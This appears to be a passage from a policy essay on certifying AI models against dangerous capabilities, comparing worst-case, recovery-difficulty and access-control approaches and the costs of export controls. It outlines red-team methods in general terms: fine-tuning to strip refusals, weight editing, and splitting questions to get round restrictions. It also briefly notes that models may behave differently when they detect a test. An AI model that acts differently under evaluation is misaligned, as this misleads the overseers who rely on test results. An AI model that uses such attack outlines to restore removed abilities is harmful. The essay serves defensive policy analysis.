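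### Judging by how hard the ability is to recover

Two AI tutors could have the same worst case but take very different amounts of effort to reach it. One might write exploits after fine-tuning on ten examples, while the other might need months of work by specialists with their own data. A strict worst-case test with a large enough budget would treat them alike, but the recovery approach distinguishes between them and gives lighter duties to developers who can show that an ability is gone.

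Tse and colleagues also support much of this. They write that the remaining risk from open weights depends largely on whether safety training survives further training. They recommend full release only if the risk stays broadly acceptable even after other people maliciously fine-tune the model. The "cannot easily be changed" test for encryption products is based on a similar idea.

The regulator would measure the money, data, skill and time needed to restore the dangerous ability. This would reward developers who filter virology out of the training data over those who only add refusals. Developers need some incentive to filter because it is expensive and removes useful knowledge from the model.

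An obvious objection to easing rules for products with "proven removal" of a dangerous ability is that the ability becomes easier to recover over time, and once one person recovers it, everyone else can copy the result. No method has yet removed an ability permanently, so regulators could easily end up easing rules for products in which it is only temporarily blocked.

The best reply is to compare the cost of restoring an ability with the cost of adding it to another downloadable model. If restoring the tutor's virology knowledge and teaching the same material to a similar free model each cost $50,000, the tutor saves an attacker nothing. If restoring it costs only $80, the tutor had kept most of the knowledge, and the developer should get no relief. This is marginal risk again, applied to the attacker's effort, so relief should lapse if restoring the ability becomes cheaper than adding it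 elsewhere.

### Certifying a product by trying to recover the ability

Both the worst-case approach and the recovery approach need the examiner to attack the product before certifying it. NIST's guidance contains many parts of such a test. It tells evaluators to get the best performance they can through prompts, supporting software and fine-tuning, and suggests testing a model without safeguards, with them, and inside the finished product. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for open-weight safeguards, combines attacks by running many with different settings and recording the worst damage. It counts an attack as successful only if the model becomes more willing to answer harmful requests and keeps most of its general ability.

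*TamperBench* covers only refusals, so a regulator would have to add tests of what the model can do once it complies. For the downloadable tutor, certification could work like this:

1. Before testing starts, the examiner fixes the exact file, the attacker's budget and the pass mark.
2. The examiner measures the tutor's hacking ability with its refusals removed.
3. Several teams try to raise that ability by fine-tuning, editing the weights and supplying tools and documents. The best result counts.
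4. The examiner checks that the altered tutor still works in general, since a broken model is of little use to an attacker.
5. The teams spend the same budget on a model that people can already download, which gives the comparison for marginal risk.
6. The tutor passes only if its best result is below the pass mark by a margin that allows for attacks nobody has invented yet.

NIST calls the allowance in the last step a margin of safety, and recommends a larger one for risks that are more severe or less certain. It also advises evaluators to account for any gap between their resources and an attacker's. For example, they can give their testers extra access or break a hard task into pieces.

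The guidance would need a lot of work before a regulator could enforce it. It is voluntary and has no pass mark, so each company judges the result against its own risk tolerance. It is also still a draft. NIST took comments on this second version until 15 March 2025, and its news page showed no final version in late November 2026. The draft's definition of a dual-use model comes from President Biden's rescinded executive order. The institute that wrote the draft became CAISI, the body involved in the Fable 5 dispute, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The center tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

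### What a failed attack proves

If the examiner recovers the tutor's hacking ability, that proves the ability is still there. A failed attempt is inconclusive, because the examiner may have lacked the right method.

If each attempt to restore the ability had a 5% chance of working, an examiner's 20 separate attempts would all fail about 36% of the time. Attackers who made 100 such attempts between them would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The real risk could be higher, because the examiner's attempts probably resemble one another and a newly invented method could work every time.

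Tse and colleagues note that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a low score may partly reflect how a model behaves when it detects a test.

Examiners can get better evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability by testing it on easier tasks. NIST recommends that stand-in tasks be at least as easy as the harm they represent. If a heavily retrained tutoring model can't find an obvious flaw in ten lines of code, it is unlikely to break into a hospital's network on its own. Failure at a full network attack is much less informative, because it might come from poor time management or a badly chosen tool. But NIST also cautions that performance on one task may poorly predict performance on another, even when the two look related.

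A certificate should record only what the examiners tried, such as attacks by three teams with $100,000 each, so that the regulator can reopen the case when someone publishes a better method.

A full test of the underlying model would be far too expensive to repeat for every app. In form B, the developer could pay for one test, and the small education firm could rely on it. If the firm fine-tuned the model, the developer could run a shorter check on that version before serving it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that restricting open weights ignores the same weakness in hosted models that customers can fine-tune. The shorter check would partly answer that objection.

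### Giving vetted users more

A question about a virus's surface proteins could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone trying to make the virus more dangerous. The words may be identical, so a classifier that reads only the conversation can't reliably distinguish the two. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes that AI companies check who is asking.

Under his scheme, the company sorts sensitive knowledge into categories and decides what proof users must provide for each. In his biology example, anyone can get basic facts, gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and detailed questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. When an answer falls into a restricted category, the system checks the user's credentials before releasing it. The scheme also makes it harder to get a restricted answer by splitting the question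 into harmless-looking parts, because the parts would be restricted too.

Wybitul estimates that identity checks would cost less than $2 per user, and that even a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries to a general AI service. That figure is an average, though. A biology tutor would encounter the checks far more often than a maths tutor, and a virologist might encounter them all day.

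Companies already run programmes of this kind. In April 2026, according to HSF Kramer, Anthropic let only a few dozen security vendors, large technology companies and the US government test its Mythos model under Project Glasswing. CSIS recommends structured access for models with strong hacking capabilities, together with secure access for defenders. NIST suggests giving vetted outside researchers versions with fewer safeguards so they can look for weaknesses.

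A credential proves who someone is, and perhaps where they work, but not what they intend, so a dishonest employee of a real laboratory could pass. Wybitul acknowledges the privacy risk of linking names to questions, and the unfairness to researchers in countries that don't issue the right certificates. He suggests privacy-preserving logs and manual approval for people without standard documents. His proposal is also untested, since nobody has shown that a system can reliably sort answers into these risk categories.

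If governments adopted trusted access as policy, they would also have to decide who chooses the trusted users. Anthropic chose its own partners in April, while the Commerce Secretary approved a list in June. A small hospital in Kenya might be on neither list, even though it needs the same defences as a large American bank. Published criteria, a right of appeal and a deadline for decisions would help.

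Trusted access can also be a stage before open release. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI gave security partners controlled access to its GLM-5.3 model, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing safety evaluations. Z.AI co-wrote that account, so it is evidence that a developer can stage a release this way, but not that the evaluations were adequate.

### The homework tutor under each approach

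| Approach | A: the developer's own tutor | B: a small firm's tutor on a hosted model | C: a downloadable tutor | Who bears most of the cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Tests of teaching and of misuse by pupils | The same tests, run by the small firm | The same tests, run by whoever offers the tutor to schools | Companies that sell to the public | Dangerous abilities unrelated to homework |
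| Worst case | Dangerous-ability tests with safeguards off | The same tests, run by the developer | The same tests after heavy fine-tuning, before release | Developers of capable models | The protection that good hosted safeguards give |
| Difficulty of recovery | Repeated jailbreak tests and deadlines for fixes | The same, plus a check of each fine-tuned version | A fine-tuning attack on the exact file, with lighter duties if it fails | Developers, especially those that publish weights | Cheaper attacks that appear later |
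| Access | Ordinary accounts for pupils and checks for restricted functions | The same, plus checks on firms that want to fine-tune | Release to vetted recipients only, which rules out a public download | Specialists who can't easily prove who they are | Dishonest insiders, stolen accounts and leaked weights |

The approaches conflict less than their defenders suggest, because each works best on a different part of the problem. For harms the tutors might do to pupils, a regulator can judge all three by their use. Access controls suit forms A and B because the developer can change a user's permissions at any time. Form C needs an attempted-recovery test before release because the developer can't change permissions afterwards.

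### What broad controls cost

Broad controls can delay the tests that regulators need. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that many of the experts who check American models for biological dangers are foreigners. If an American evaluator in San Francisco shows a Canadian colleague a model's unpublished instructions for making the poison ricin, that may be a deemed export to Canada.

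A licence can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish their evaluations within weeks. A company can delay its launch, leave foreign experts out of the testing, or risk penalties. The exclusion for published information often doesn't help, because a company's test results are confidential and a model trained on public papers can combine their contents into new information.

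The licensing burden varies a good deal. Under the Commerce Department's rules, companies can share some of this technology without a licence with nationals of Australia Group members, which include Canada, Britain and most other Western allies. The State Department's arms rules, which cover biological agents modified for military use, are stricter because their exemptions for close allies exclude those agents. Both departments can issue authorisations lasting several years, so a laboratory with a stable team may face the longest delay only once.

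American testers working alone might also worry that getting a model to describe a weapon would break the rule against assisting biological weapons programmes. Bloomfield and colleagues think such testing should be legal, but want the government to say so.

They don't identify a particular evaluation that a licence delayed. Their best evidence that the problem is real is OpenAI's October 2025 submission to the White House, which listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". OpenAI benefits from lighter rules, but its request for a general authorisation to test for weapons risks was fairly modest.

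Export controls can also encourage testing. If a company could be liable when its public model gave controlled information to a foreigner, it would have a reason to check beforehand whether the model could do this. Bloomfield and colleagues would keep that incentive and create a safe harbour for approved evaluators, with staff screening, record-keeping and audits. Any regulator that required attempted-recovery tests should have the safe harbour in place first, because those tests would produce far more of the information that export controls restrict.

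Broad controls on open weights would also hurt users, such as a village school that might have no other AI tutor. Tse and colleagues point out that people can run open models without a reliable internet connection and adapt them to languages that large companies neglect.

### What narrow controls cost

A regulator can't correct the mistake of approving a dangerous AI tutor that people can download, whereas if it wrongly delays a harmless one for two months, pupils lose two months of lessons.

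This is a good reason to be stricter about publishing weights than about hosting a model. But it can't be enough on its own to block a release, because no test can prove that an ability is absent, and every open release would then be blocked. Regulators can limit it by considering marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what already exists. If attackers can already download something just as useful, blocking the tutor deprives pupils of it without protecting anyone.

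### A published threshold instead of private letters

The US government would need a legal instrument to apply whichever approach it chose. In June 2026 it used a private letter to Anthropic. HSF Kramer thinks such letters make the rules more prone to sudden change or reversal, and Mayer Brown says the episode created uncertainty for AI and cloud companies.

The Commerce Department could instead publish a technical threshold in its 0Y521 series, a temporary category for new technologies it wants to control before they have a permanent place on the control list. The Defense and State departments have to agree to each entry, which publicly describes the item and applies to every exporter. An entry lasts a year unless the Commerce Department extends it. In January 2020 the department used the series to control software that uses neural networks to automate the analysis of geospatial imagery.

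An entry for AI might cover the unpublished weights of any model that can be fine-tuned, within a stated budget, to write working exploits for more than half of a fixed set of browser flaws. Developers could test their models against this threshold before launch, and rival models with the same hidden ability would face the same rule. The one-year limit would also force officials to reconsider the threshold as freely available models improved.

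Companies would be tempted to train models that score just below a public threshold, much as the seed producers worked around the crop rules. Officials could limit this by publishing the method and threshold but keeping the test questions secret. The entry would not settle whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export. The exclusion for published software would still exempt most models that anyone can download.

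It would also be slower than a letter, which matters in an emergency such as the discovery of a universal jailbreak. The department could keep letters for emergencies and let each one lapse after, say, 60 days unless it had by then published an entry that applied the same standard to everyone.
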